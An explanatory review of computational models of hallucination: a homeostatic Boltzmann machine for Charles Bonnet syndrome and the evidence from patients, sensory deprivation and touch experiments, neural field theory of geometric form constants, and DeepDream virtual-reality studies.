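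In the 2013 version, half the trials had low acetylcholine and half had high, and the units adapted to their average activity over both. Activity was about twice as high in the low-acetylcholine trials, where most hallucinations occurred, as in the others. The model therefore predicts that patients' visual cortex is more active during hallucinations than it was during ordinary seeing.

Drowsiness changes many things besides acetylcholine levels, and Altieri and Battaglini list other triggers, including stress, darkness, intense light and social isolation. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence of abnormal acetylcholine in the syndrome, but their explanation relies only on normal rises and falls in its level.

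### Is the visual cortex more excitable?

If rising excitability causes the hallucinations, patients who have them should have a more excitable visual cortex than people with equally impaired vision who do not hallucinate. Painter and colleagues tested this in 2018 with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Volunteers with macular degeneration, which damages central vision, did a task in their peripheral vision while images flickered. According to Prevent Blindness' *Possible Cause of Charles Bonnet Syndrome Discovered*, people with the syndrome had much larger responses to peripheral stimulation than people without hallucinations.

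This supports the idea of greater excitability, but not obviously where the model predicts it. These patients still see in the periphery, and in the half-field experiment hallucinations did not appear in the half that kept its input. According to a commentary on the study, reported by the medical news site HCPLive, the measurements were averages across the cortex, so the extra excitability could be confined to certain areas.

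A larger set of tests gave mixed results. *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 patients with 18 people of similar age and eyesight who had never hallucinated. The first test measured the weakest magnetic pulse that made each person see a flash. The median was 73% of the machine's maximum in the 14 patients tested and 78% in 15 controls, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). However, patients who saw flashes with weaker pulses tended to have more severe hallucinations (correlation −0.65).

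The researchers then used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while people moved their eyes across a checkerboard or looked at a grey screen. The patients' early visual areas responded less to the checkerboard than the controls' did. daSilva Morgan and colleagues attribute this to constant background activity, which would limit how much further activity could rise. If so, both the larger responses in Painter's experiment and the smaller ones here are signs of hyperexcitability. The scan measured only the difference between the two conditions, so it could not show that activity at rest was raised. The difference in the two earliest areas was also slight (t = 1.85, p = 0.036) and would not be significant in a two-tailed test.

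Their EEG results offer some support for the acetylcholine idea. The median ratio of slow theta waves to faster alpha waves was 0.90 in the ten patients with mainly complex hallucinations and 0.38 in the controls. In Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body disease, researchers use a high ratio as an indirect marker of impaired acetylcholine function. But theta activity also increases with age, and these ten patients were on average four years older than the controls. Measuring acetylcholine function directly would require a brain scan with a tracer for the acetylcholine system.

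Sixteen of the 19 patients then took part in a trial of weak electrical current intended to inhibit the primary visual cortex. Their hallucinations became significantly less frequent, as the model's suppression experiment would suggest. Patients with weaker alpha waves before the trial were more likely to benefit. Researchers often take weaker alpha waves as a sign of greater excitability.

In *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain* (2024), Bridge and colleagues compared people with low vision who did and did not have Charles Bonnet syndrome. They found no difference in the levels of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, or glutamate, its main excitatory one. This does not refute the model, which does not specify which chemicals change. But the model's biases stay raised between hallucinations, so there should be some lasting biological difference between the groups.

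### What happens just before a hallucination

Most of daSilva Morgan and colleagues' patients were not hallucinating during the tests, but Hahamy and colleagues scanned five patients who were. Three of them could report each hallucination as it came, by speaking or pressing a button. For comparison, 13 sighted people watched films made to imitate the hallucinations, and 11 blind people without hallucinations imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns.

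Hallucinations activated areas throughout the visual system, in a pattern that partly overlapped with seeing and with the blind group's imagery, but their timing differed. In early and intermediate visual areas, activity began to rise on average 2.33 scans before a patient reported a hallucination. In the sighted group, it rose at about the moment an image appeared (0.26 scans before). During hallucinations, the rise came later in higher areas, and in a face-selective area it began only one scan before the report. Visual imagery did not show this sequence.

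If patients reported their hallucinations late, their brain activity could falsely appear to start before the hallucinations did. The three patients said that they could report hallucinations as promptly as they had once reported things they saw. Hahamy and colleagues add that a reporting delay would have shifted activity in all the visual areas equally. The comparison with sighted people is less secure, because the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) when the researchers timed sighted participants' activity from the participants' own button presses.

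Hahamy and colleagues conclude that spontaneous activity builds up in the early visual cortex until it triggers activity in the rest of the visual system. In the Boltzmann machine, however, the coordinated content comes from the higher layers. The two accounts are compatible if early activity triggers an episode and higher areas determine what appears. One test would be whether activity in the early visual cortex, before the patient reports a hallucination, already differs between, say, a face and a pattern.

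The simulation with a blank image is probably the wrong comparison here, because random noise as input is closer to the spontaneous cortical activity that Hahamy and colleagues describe. As the network adapted to the blank image, its first hidden layer regained activity later than the second, and this delay was shorter when the input was noise. However, adaptation in the network represents hours or days, while the build-up before a hallucination lasts only a few scans.

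Jolly, Assaf and colleagues (2026), in *EEG changes associated with hallucinations caused by Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, looked for a faster signal. They obtained usable recordings from six patients, who had 21 hallucinations on average and pressed a button at the start and end of each. Alpha power at the back of the head was lower in the half-second before the start press than in the 1.5 seconds after it (p = 0.005). It did not change significantly around the end press, so the finger movement alone does not explain the result. Alpha power was also lower from nine seconds to one second before the start press than during the hallucination.

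These results suggest that hallucinations begin when the visual cortex is briefly more excitable. But alpha power also falls when people see something, and patients press the button after a delay, so Jolly and colleagues could not tell whether the drop in alpha power came before the hallucination or was a response to it. If brief excitability does start hallucinations, the model's biases change too slowly to explain their timing, and it would need a faster mechanism, such as the balance factor.

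None of these studies settled whether the cortex is more active during hallucinations than during ordinary sight. Hahamy and colleagues recorded activity during both but chose not to compare its strength, because the films were smaller and less realistic than the hallucinations. They also did not test the prediction that interfering with homeostatic adaptation after sight loss would delay or prevent the syndrome. Reichert and colleagues also suggested that raising activity in deprived areas with unspecific stimulation might prevent hallucinations. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that noisy input makes hallucinations start sooner. The stimulation would have to be strong enough to meet the units' activity targets by itself, without forming an image.

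### Why most people with sight loss never hallucinate

At the normal balance, the network hallucinates whenever its input stays blank for long enough, but most people who lose their sight do not have complex hallucinations. Altieri and Battaglini cite a pooled prevalence of 10.2% among eye patients in general and 24.6% in vision rehabilitation. The true rates may be higher because some patients keep quiet about what they see. In one study, 63% of those interviewed feared that others would think them mentally ill.

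Reichert and colleagues put the rate of complex hallucinations at 11% to 15%. They suggest that neurons can adjust their excitability only so far and that this limit varies between people. If the limits followed a bell curve and hallucinations needed a shift in excitability 1.04 standard deviations above the average limit, about 15% of people would hallucinate. If drowsiness or a little noisy input reduced the required shift by half a standard deviation, that share would double to about 30%. Modest differences in arousal or remaining sight could therefore have a large effect on who hallucinates. But nobody has measured these limits in patients, and the same reasoning could fit almost any rate.

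Alternatively, the visual cortex of people who don't hallucinate may get enough activity from elsewhere. The man who saw miniature cartoons later saw flashes when he heard unexpected sounds, which suggests that signals from other senses can reach the visual cortex after sight loss. If the neurons of people who never hallucinate have reached a limit, their visual cortex should remain less active than it was before they lost their sight, but if other signals have made up for the lost input, its activity should be close to normal. Hahamy and colleagues call for a comparison of spontaneous activity in blind people with and without hallucinations, which could help decide between the two explanations.

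The time of onset is also hard to explain. In daSilva Morgan and colleagues' patients, hallucinations began anywhere from immediately to 19 years after sight loss, whereas homeostatic adaptation takes hours to days. An immediate onset could mean that sight had been failing for some time and the neurons had already adapted. A delay of 19 years would need a later change, such as further loss of sight or a decline in acetylcholine, to trigger hallucinations in a cortex that had adapted long before.

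## Hallucination under sensory deprivation: monotonous, noisy and missing input

Many patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome still have some sight, and healthy volunteers can hallucinate while looking at plenty of light. A blank image represents neither group well, so Reichert and colleagues repeated their Boltzmann machine experiment with random noise and with an ordinary training image that never changed.

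### Noise instead of blankness

In the noise experiment, the researchers turned a random 10% of the pixels white on a black background, choosing new pixels for every image. The noise contained no shapes or digits, yet hallucinations appeared after fewer iterations and with smaller changes in the biases than with blank images.

The logistic curve suggests why noise makes quiet units more active. A unit with a bias of −3 and no other input is on 4.7% of the time. If noise adds 1.5 to its input half the time and subtracts 1.5 the other half, the average input stays the same, but the unit is on 18.2% of the time in the first case and 1.1% in the second, or 9.7% overall. This is because, near the bottom of the curve, an increase in input raises activity more than an equal decrease lowers it. With noise, a smaller rise in bias is therefore enough for groups of connected units to start switching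 one another on.

Reichert and colleagues use this result to explain why hallucinations tend to stop in patients who go completely blind. If there is a limit to how excitable neurons can become, they may need some remaining input, even noise, for hallucinations to begin. Alternatively, the cortex may slowly reorganise after sight is lost. Hallucinations do not always stop, since Hahamy and colleagues' patients still had them while blind or nearly blind.

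### A picture that never changes

In the second variant, the researchers held a single training image on the visible units for the whole experiment. Overall activity started at about its usual level in the digit network and above that level in the shape network, so a rule that only restored total activity would not have made either network more excitable.

At first the decoded images matched the input. As the biases adapted, overall activity fell, most clearly in the shape network, and then recovered as the network began to represent objects that were not in the picture. In the shape network, a hallucinated object did not necessarily share any part with the real one, so these states count as hallucinations rather than misperceptions of the shape that was present.

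Each unit adapts separately. Suppose the fixed image is a 3. A unit that responds only to 3s has a target activity of about 0.1, but is now on perhaps 95% of the time. At the digit network's adaptation rate of 0.04, its bias falls by 0.04 × 0.85 = 0.034 per iteration. A unit that responds only to 7s has the same target but is never on, so its bias rises by 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 per iteration. The units for the 3 therefore lose excitability more than eight times as fast as the units for the 7 gain it. This would account for the temporary fall in activity, since the 3 fades before the units for any other digit are excitable enough to replace it.

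The adapted biases outweighed the input, but information about the picture still reached the higher layers. When the researchers modestly strengthened the bottom-up signals, using the balance factor from their acetylcholine experiments, the network reliably represented the actual image again.

The model therefore hallucinates when its input lacks variety, and a lack of light is just one way to produce this condition. This implies that people who looked at one scene for days should begin to see things that aren't in it. Reichert and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on impoverished input since the 1960s. A fair test would also be difficult because people move their eyes. Even in a bare room, each glance changes the input to early visual areas, whereas the network's input stayed identical.

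### A Boltzmann machine for touch

People who have lost a limb often still feel it, and researchers have long compared Charles Bonnet syndrome with these phantom sensations. In *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis*, Deistler, Yener and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same adaptation rule could produce hallucinations of touch.

Their artificial skin was a patch of 18 hexagonal cells in a 3 × 6 grid, each with three force sensors. A cell counted as touched if its strongest reading within a 1.25-second window passed a threshold. The training set had only three patterns, each a triangle of three touched cells. The network had one visible unit for each cell and two hidden layers of 18 units. Coloured lights on the skin showed the touches and the patterns decoded from the network.

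To score a decoded pattern, Deistler and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets of cells:

D = 2 × (cells on in both) ÷ (cells on in the first + cells on in the second)

They took the best match with any of the three triangles. A perfect triangle scores 1, two correct cells plus a wrong one score 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, a single correct cell on its own scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, and an empty pattern scores 0. They tried two layouts of connections, one in a row and one in a ring, which gave every unit in a layer the same number of inputs. The scores are averages over ten trials:

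| Input | Ring | Row |
|---|---|---|
| A trained triangle | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| A triangle with two of its three cells off | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Blank, before adaptation | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Blank, after 2,000 steps of adaptation | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Adaptation clearly improved the patterns, and some later ones were complete triangles. But the scores were already well above 0 before adaptation, so the network produced fragments from blank input from the start, whereas Reichert and colleagues' network at first produced blank decoded images. The touch experiment therefore shows that adaptation can turn fragments into learned patterns, but it is weaker evidence that adaptation can start hallucinations after a silent period. The network could also have memorised the patterns, since it had only three to learn.

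Deistler and colleagues found that the networks whose scores fell furthest with blank input also gained most from adaptation (correlations of 0.71 and 0.84 for the two layouts). These correlations are less informative than they look because they calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the same blank-input score, so an unusually low blank-input score would tend to make both large anyway.

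They also note that phantom sensations begin within 24 hours of amputation in half of patients and within a week in another quarter, which is consistent with a process that takes hours to weeks. The simulation can't test this because its steps don't correspond to any particular length of time.

### Blindfolds and uniform fields

Experiments on healthy people resemble the models more closely, because the researchers know exactly when deprivation began. Most of the volunteers who hallucinated during the five-day blindfold experiment started hallucinating within a day, which fits slow adaptation reasonably well.

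There is also evidence that the visual cortex becomes more excitable. *Short-term visual deprivation reduces interference effects of task-irrelevant facial expressions* describes an experiment in which participants spent 180 minutes without visual input. After 45 minutes, weaker magnetic pulses to the back of the head were enough to make them see flashes. The required strength stayed lower for two hours after they could see again, then returned to its original level. This supports the model more directly than comparisons of patients with and without hallucinations, since the researchers followed the same people before, during and after deprivation. However, 45 minutes is short for homeostatic adaptation as Reichert and colleagues describe it, so a faster process may also contribute.

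Some effects appear even sooner. According to *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia*, Nair and Brang deprived 77 sighted people of visual input for as little as five minutes and then played sounds, which made 57.1% of them see flashes or patterns. The Boltzmann machine would still be in its silent period at this stage, and it lacks the auditory input that triggered these effects. The quick onset suggests that connections between hearing and vision already exist and that darkness makes their effects noticeable.

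In a Ganzfeld, the eye receives plenty of light but no edges. The model's blank image may represent a Ganzfeld better than it represents blindness, because the visible units stand for neurons in early visual cortex, many of which respond to edges and would respond little to a uniform field.

Most Ganzfeld hallucinations are simple, but *From dots to faces* (Chkhaidze, Reeder and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people saw fish, sharks and ocean scenes that seemed to reflect the colour of the light and the sounds being played. Only about 20% of the participants were open to such influences. The Boltzmann machine shows no comparable effect because its only input is the image.

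*A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* notes that researchers studying sensory deprivation, perceptual isolation and visual disorders have compiled similar lists of what people see. The lists range from points and flashes of light, through grids, cobwebs and branching forms, to animated figures and scenes. The Boltzmann machine may help explain the animated figures, but not why grids and cobwebs are so common.

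### Flicker is stimulation, not deprivation

Flickering light produces many of the same patterns. In 1819 the physiologist Jan Purkinje described the regular figures he saw when he waved his hand between his closed eyes and the sun. Flicker is strong rhythmic stimulation, so hallucinations during it are not evidence about what happens when input is missing, although researchers often discuss flicker together with the Ganzfeld.

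Flicker is still useful for studying what people hallucinate, because it works within minutes and thousands of people can try it at home. Chkhaidze and colleagues analysed written descriptions from 4,365 people who had watched a screen alternate between red and black 7.5 times a second for about ten minutes. Participants also rated the vividness of their visual imagery from 0 (none) to 10 (as vivid as real perception). Topic-modelling software sorted the sentences in their descriptions into 28 themes.

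People with vivid imagery more often described faces, hallways, city skylines and forests, while those with weak imagery more often described movement, flashes and lines. Chkhaidze and colleagues suggest that early visual areas produce simple patterns in nearly everyone. They suggest that seeing objects also depends on how well higher areas coordinate with early ones, and that this coordination would vary with the strength of a person's imagery.

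The relationship was weak. The themes explained about 5% of the variation in imagery ratings, and a classifier could identify people with weak imagery better than chance, but not those with moderate or strong imagery. People with vivid imagery also wrote longer descriptions. The researchers scored each theme by the person's best-matching sentence, so longer descriptions had more chances to match. Length cannot explain the whole relationship, since some themes were more common among people with weak imagery. But the study didn't record brain activity, so it can't show whether stronger top-down signals produced the faces or whether vivid imagers were more willing to describe an ambiguous pattern as a face.

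### How stripes in the cortex become tunnels and spirals

In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver sorted simple hallucinations into four groups, which he called form constants: lattices and honeycombs, cobwebs, tunnels and funnels, and spirals. Ermentrout and Cowan (1979), in *A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns*, explained these patterns without any stored images.

Ermentrout and Cowan had good reason to look for the source of the patterns in the brain rather than the eye. People see the patterns in total darkness, and in one experiment LSD caused visual hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind people, some of whom had no eyes. They modelled the visual cortex as a flat sheet of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in which connection strength depends only on distance. They showed that if excitation increases and inhibition weakens, the sheet's uniform resting state can become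 unstable and give way to a regular pattern.

Tamekue and Ching (2025), in *Control of Neural Field Equations with Step-Function Inputs*, use a simpler equation of the same family, with a single population of neurons. Without sensory input, it is

∂a(x, t)/∂t = −α a(x, t) + μ ∫ w(x − y) f(a(y, t)) dy

Here a(x, t) is the activity at point x in the cortex at time t, α is the rate at which activity dies away, and f is an S-shaped response curve with f(0) = 0. The function w gives the effect of one point on another. It is positive at short distances and negative at longer ones, so each point excites its close neighbours and inhibits those further off. The number μ sets the overall strength of these interactions.

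Now add very faint stripes, cos(kx), to the uniform state. The number k is 2π divided by the spacing of the stripes. While they remain faint, the stripes grow or fade at the rate

−α + μ f′(0) W(k)

where f′(0) is the slope of the response curve at rest and W(k), the Fourier transform of w, measures how strongly the connections reinforce stripes with that spacing. For a simple example, let α and f′(0) both be 1 and let W(k) = exp(−k²) − exp(−4k²), in arbitrary units of distance:

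| Spacing of the stripes | W(k) | Growth rate at μ = 2 | Growth rate at μ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes (uniform change) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 20.9 | 0.22 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| 9.2 | 0.47 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| 5.2 | 0.23 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| 3.1 | 0.02 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

Every pattern fades at μ = 2, which is below the critical value of 1 ÷ 0.472 = 2.12. Just above the critical value, only stripes spaced about 9.2 apart can grow. When stripes are narrower, active points in neighboring stripes inhibit each other, and when they are wider, points within the same stripe do. Random firing contains faint traces of every spacing, and the connections amplify the one near 9.2 until the S-shaped response curve limits its growth. On a two-dimensional sheet, stripes can run in any direction and combine to form squares or hexagons.

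A person does not see straight stripes, though, because the cortex holds a distorted map of the visual field. Let r be the distance of a point from the centre of gaze and θ its angle around the centre. Except very near the centre, the point's position in the cortex is roughly

x = A ln(r ÷ r₀), y = Bθ

where A, B and r₀ are constants. A vertical stripe in the cortex has a constant x, and therefore a constant r, so the person sees a ring. Evenly spaced stripes produce rings whose radii grow by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.5 and the first ring is 2 degrees from the centre, the next are at 3, 4.5 and 6.75 degrees, which looks like a tunnel. Horizontal stripes have a constant θ and appear as rays spreading from the centre, like a funnel. Sloping stripes combine the two and appear as spirals.

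The theory also gives a physical size that can be checked. Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *What Geometric Visual Hallucinations Tell Us about the Visual Cortex*, estimate that people see 30 to 36 stripes on average, which corresponds to a spacing of 2.4 to 3.2 mm in the primary visual cortex. This is about twice the spacing of hypercolumns, the repeating groups of neurons that together respond to edges at every angle.

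The 1979 model leaves out these preferences for particular angles. Bressloff and colleagues added them, along with long-range connections between neurons that prefer similar angles, and matched honeycombs and cobwebs better. Some reported images, such as a tunnel with a lattice on its walls, remain more complicated than the model's basic patterns. The source of the extra excitability is also uncertain. Ermentrout and Cowan considered LSD's effect on a group of brainstem cells that inhibit the cortex, but noted that blocking these cells is not enough to make people hallucinate.

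### Patterns without feedback, objects with learned layers

Ermentrout and Cowan write that "negative feedback" must dominate in the sheet, meaning inhibition between neurons in the same area. No higher area sends signals back, and the patterns do not depend on anything the cortex has learned about images. The model is recurrent because of its lateral connections, but it is not "feedback-driven" in the top-down sense.

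The model shows that simple hallucinations can arise without a top-down signal, but it does not show that they always do. Fohlmeister and colleagues (1995) asked whether the form constants come from early visual areas or from feedback, and adopted early visual areas as their working hypothesis. The review *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* describes the mechanism behind flicker-induced hallucinations as still debated, with possible roles for the primary visual cortex, its loops with the thalamus, and higher areas.

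Lateral connections of this kind can repeat a stripe or a hexagon across the cortex, but they don't specify an object such as a cat. Ermentrout and Cowan expected that complex hallucinations would involve more of the cortex. The Boltzmann machine is consistent with this, since it needed its third hidden layer to hallucinate whole shapes. Both models start to hallucinate when excitability rises, and in both the connections determine what appears. The connections in Ermentrout and Cowan's model depend only on distance, while those in the Boltzmann machine were shaped by thousands of images.

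Neither model covers everything people see in deprivation experiments. The Boltzmann machine lacks the mechanism that produces the stripes because it has no connections within a layer. The cortical sheet has no higher layers to turn a lattice into a face. The two could be combined if patterns in early visual cortex served as input to learned higher layers, replacing the random dots in Reichert and colleagues' noise experiment. A direct test would be to give the Boltzmann machine stripes or lattices during adaptation and see whether they change which objects it hallucinates and how soon.

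## DeepDream in virtual reality as a simulation of psychedelic imagery

Psychedelic imagery often develops from something already in the scene. In 2015, engineers at Google published DeepDream, an algorithm that produces similar-looking pictures. It repeatedly alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of an image classifier already detects in it, until eyes and dogs' heads fill the clouds and leaves. Unlike the Boltzmann machine, the classifier cannot generate images by itself, so an outside program makes every change to the picture. Researchers at the University of Sussex later applied DeepDream to a panoramic film and showed the result to volunteers in a virtual reality headset.

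### How the algorithm changes a picture

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, introduced the method as a way to find out what each layer of a classifier responds to. The program passes a picture through the classifier up to a chosen layer. It then calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the layer's activity, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that activity, and passes the new picture through again.

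Let x_i be the brightness of pixel *i* and a_k the activity of unit *k* in the chosen layer. According to Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's notebook, the program maximises the L2 norm of the layer's activity, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Half the sum of squares has its maximum in the same place and is easier to work with:

L = ½ Σ_k a_k²

The gradient g_i is the rate at which L rises as pixel *i* gets brighter:

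g_i = Σ_k a_k × (∂a_k ÷ ∂x_i)

Here the activity a_k multiplies each unit's contribution, so the units that already respond most strongly have the most influence on the change. A copy of the original code on GitHub gives the update:

new x_i = x_i + s × g_i ÷ (average size of g over all pixels)

The step size *s* sets how much the pixel values change. Because of the division, the average change is the same however strongly the layer responds.

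Take a picture of two pixels and a layer of two units. One unit responds when the left pixel is brighter, with activity x₁ − x₂, and the other when the right pixel is brighter, with activity x₂ − x₁. Neither activity can fall below zero. If the left pixel starts at 0.52 and the right at 0.48, the first unit has an activity of 0.04 and the second is silent. The gradient is 0.04 for the left pixel and −0.04 for the right, with an average size of 0.04, so a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the left pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the right:

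| Updates | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activity of the "left brighter" unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 5 (at the limits of brightness) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two pixels started with a barely visible difference and are now black and white. If the right pixel had started slightly brighter, the result would have been reversed, and two equal pixels would not have changed. In a real classifier, even a plain grey picture may activate some units. Mordvintsev and colleagues also obtained elaborate scenes from random noise.

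In a deep classifier, a pixel affects the chosen layer only through the layers in between. To calculate that effect, the program works backwards from the chosen layer, multiplying the effects along each route and adding the products together. This is backpropagation, the usual method for training networks. Training uses the result to adjust the connection weights, whereas DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

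The program also repeats the process at several sizes, called octaves. It starts with a smaller copy of the picture, alters it, enlarges it and alters it again. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* explains that patterns from the smaller copies gain finer detail in the larger ones. Without this step, all the patterns come out at about the same scale.

### Textures from low layers, animals from high ones

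Units in low layers respond to simple features such as edges at particular angles, so strengthening their activity covers the picture with strokes and ornamental patterns. Units in higher layers combine many of these features over a larger area, and strengthening their activity produces eyes, faces or whole animals.

DeepDream's imagery depends on the classifier's training images. Mordvintsev and colleagues' classifier, trained mostly on animals, turned clouds into birds and fish. One trained on places produced buildings. When they searched for the picture that a classifier most strongly labelled "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached, possibly because the training photographs always showed someone lifting them. Eyes may be so common because they look similar in many of the animals the classifier learned to distinguish.

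The animals are so jumbled because L adds up activity over the whole picture, so turning any patch into another head can increase it, whether or not that head has a body. The Boltzmann machine, by contrast, tended to settle on a single object because its connections made incompatible parts inhibit one another.

The textures from low layers poorly match the tunnels and spirals that people report. In Ermentrout and Cowan's theory, a distorted map produces those shapes. A standard classifier lacks this map, so there is no particular reason to expect it to produce tunnels rather than other patterns.

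### The Hallucination Machine

In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017), Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues wanted to separate the visual effects of psychedelics from the drugs' other effects on the body. They filmed the Sussex campus with a panoramic camera at 16 frames per second and ran DeepDream on every frame, using a classifier trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Volunteers sat on a stool and watched the film in a headset that tracked their head movements, so they could look around the scene but not walk through it.

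For the experiments, the researchers chose a high layer of the network and made 32 updates to each frame at each of three sizes, each 1.8 times as large as the last. That comes to 96 updates per frame, or about 276,000 for three minutes of film. Treating each frame separately would have made the patterns change abruptly 16 times a second, so the researchers blended patterns from each frame into the next, at a strength of 0.9 where the picture was moving and 0.1 where it was still.

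The researchers made two more films with the same settings but lower layers of the network. Using a middle layer produced parts of objects, and using a low layer produced geometric patterns. The researchers suggest that complex and simple hallucinations might likewise come from different levels of the visual system. Nobody rated these two films in the experiments, so this part of the comparison depends on how the films look.

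In the first experiment, 12 people watched the altered film and the original, in an order that varied between participants, and answered 17 questions about each. The questions came from a questionnaire on altered states that an earlier study had given to 15 people after intravenous psilocybin. After correction for the number of questions, the altered film scored significantly higher than the original on seven: intensity, patterns, imagery, arousal, strangeness, vividness and the sense of space. The difference for patterns was nearly four standard deviations, as expected given how many patterns the altered film contained.

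The comparison with psilocybin is much weaker. Suzuki and colleagues had drug data for 14 of the questions and used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a difference than no difference. They counted a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below a third as evidence against one. Only intensity exceeded 3, with the film less intense than the drug. The other 13 values lay between the two limits, so no question provided evidence that the experiences were the same. Conventional tests found no significant differences, but with groups of 12 and 15 people, the averages had to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to be significant after correction.

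Even if people gave similar questionnaire answers after DeepDream in virtual reality and after psychedelics, that would not show that DeepDream caused the similarity. *Dissolving yourself in connection to others*, a 2021 study of group virtual reality sessions that did not use DeepDream, reports weakened ego and feelings of connection comparable to those under psychedelics.

The second experiment tested whether the film distorts time, as psychedelics often do. While watching, 22 new participants heard tones of three pitches and tried to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds, depending on the pitch. The researchers excluded one person who had mixed up the durations. The others held the button for averages of 1.75, 2.41 and 4.38 seconds. The type of film made no detectable difference to these times, and the Bayes factor of 0.194 favoured no effect by about five to one. Participants'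 estimates of how long the film lasted and how fast time passed did not differ between films either.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucination-like images alone are not enough to distort the sense of time, and that the distortion under drugs may depend on the drugs' wider effects. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it separates the imagery from those other effects, which always occur together when researchers give someone a drug. But it applies only to three-minute stretches of film watched during a timing task. Participants also felt less "really there" in the altered film than in the original, although the researchers had chosen virtual reality to make the experience immersive.

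### Brain signals and flexible thinking

Other researchers have since used similar films to look for further effects of psychedelics. In *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 20 people who watched a two-minute film clip and then its DeepDream version on an ordinary monitor. Some researchers associate psychedelic states with higher entropy, meaning less predictable brain activity. Greco's team measured entropy from the order of five successive values in the signal, which can be arranged in 120 ways. A steadily rising signal always has the same order and scores 0, while pure noise has every order equally often and scores 1. Their main measure also gave more weight to larger swings.

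Entropy at the front of the head was higher during the altered clip (p = 0.036). Recording sites also had more connections with each other in the gamma band, from 25 to 45 cycles per second (p = 0.016). Lempel–Ziv complexity, another common measure of entropy, did not differ significantly.

Everyone saw the altered clip second because the researchers feared that seeing it first would affect how people watched the original. Many participants did not notice that the two clips were related. Because the order was fixed, tiredness or restlessness could also have contributed to the difference. The altered clip was also busier, and the study did not compare it with an equally busy clip without DeepDream's patterns.

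In *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022) used a headset to show 52 students five minutes of natural scenes and five minutes of DeepDream versions of them, in varied order. The DeepDream versions again scored higher on questions about patterns, imagery and strangeness. After each set, the students thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick and did a Stroop task, in which they named the colour of a word and ignored its meaning.

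The number of different uses did not change significantly, nor did speed or accuracy in the Stroop task. The evidence for greater flexibility comes from more elaborate analyses. In a model of the Stroop decisions, automatic responses had less influence after the altered films (p = 0.012). In a network that linked uses suggested by the same people, the average path between two uses fell from 4.05 links to 3.39. To test the network results, Rastelli and colleagues left out one participant or one answer at a time and treated the resulting networks as separate data points. But any two networks that each omit one participant share 50 of the 52 participants, so the very small p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

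Brizzi, Pupillo and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberdelics*, found clearer changes in performance. They tested 50 people before and after ten minutes in a virtual Japanese garden and after ten minutes in its DeepDream version:

| Average score | Before | After the garden | After the DeepDream garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility in thinking of uses | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extra time when word and colour conflicted | 45% | 49% | 31% |
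| Anxiety | 48.5 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Distress (0 to 100) | 24.4 | 19.4 | 29.4 |

The DeepDream garden improved both measures of flexibility. An earlier pilot by the same group, *Exploring the Relaxing Effects of Hallucinatory Simulated Experiences in Virtual Reality*, had reported that the hallucinatory version reduced anxiety. It did so in the larger study too, but the unaltered garden reduced anxiety more, so DeepDream itself probably did not cause the reduction.

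In *Immersive exposure to simulated visual hallucinations modulates high-level human cognition*, Greco, Rastelli and colleagues (2025) report that after DeepDream films, switching between tasks impaired people's performance less, but their automatic word associations did not change. Rastelli and colleagues note that unusual experiences of many kinds can make thinking more flexible. To find out whether DeepDream's patterns matter, researchers would need to compare its films with equally strange ones made without a neural network, which none of these studies did. Brizzi and colleagues acknowledge the need for more control films.

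Some of the effects on the brain also differ from those of drugs. Brizzi and colleagues cite a study that found increased alpha waves after a psychedelic-style session in virtual reality, whereas psychedelic drugs suppress them. The Debrief's *Cyberdelics enable researchers to produce mind altering VR hallucinations* reports that Giuseppe Riva, one of the *Cyberdelics* researchers, said it has yet to be verified whether the effects are neurobiologically comparable to those of psilocybin or LSD.

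### Does a gradient calculation count as feedback?

In DeepDream, a high layer determines what appears in the picture, which resembles top-down influence, but it affects later passes only through the altered picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe a "feedback loop" in which a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike with every pass. Each pass starts afresh from the pixels. Suzuki and colleagues state that their classifier is purely feedforward, meaning that its higher layers send nothing to its lower ones.

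DeepDream's backward pass through the layers uses the same weights as the forward pass, much as connections in the Boltzmann machine have one weight for both directions. In the Boltzmann machine, a signal from above becomes part of a lower unit's input and can switch the unit on while the image stays fixed. DeepDream instead uses its backward values to calculate how much the chosen layer's activity would change if a pixel were slightly brighter. These values are not input to any unit, so the units' activity changes only after the program alters the pixels.

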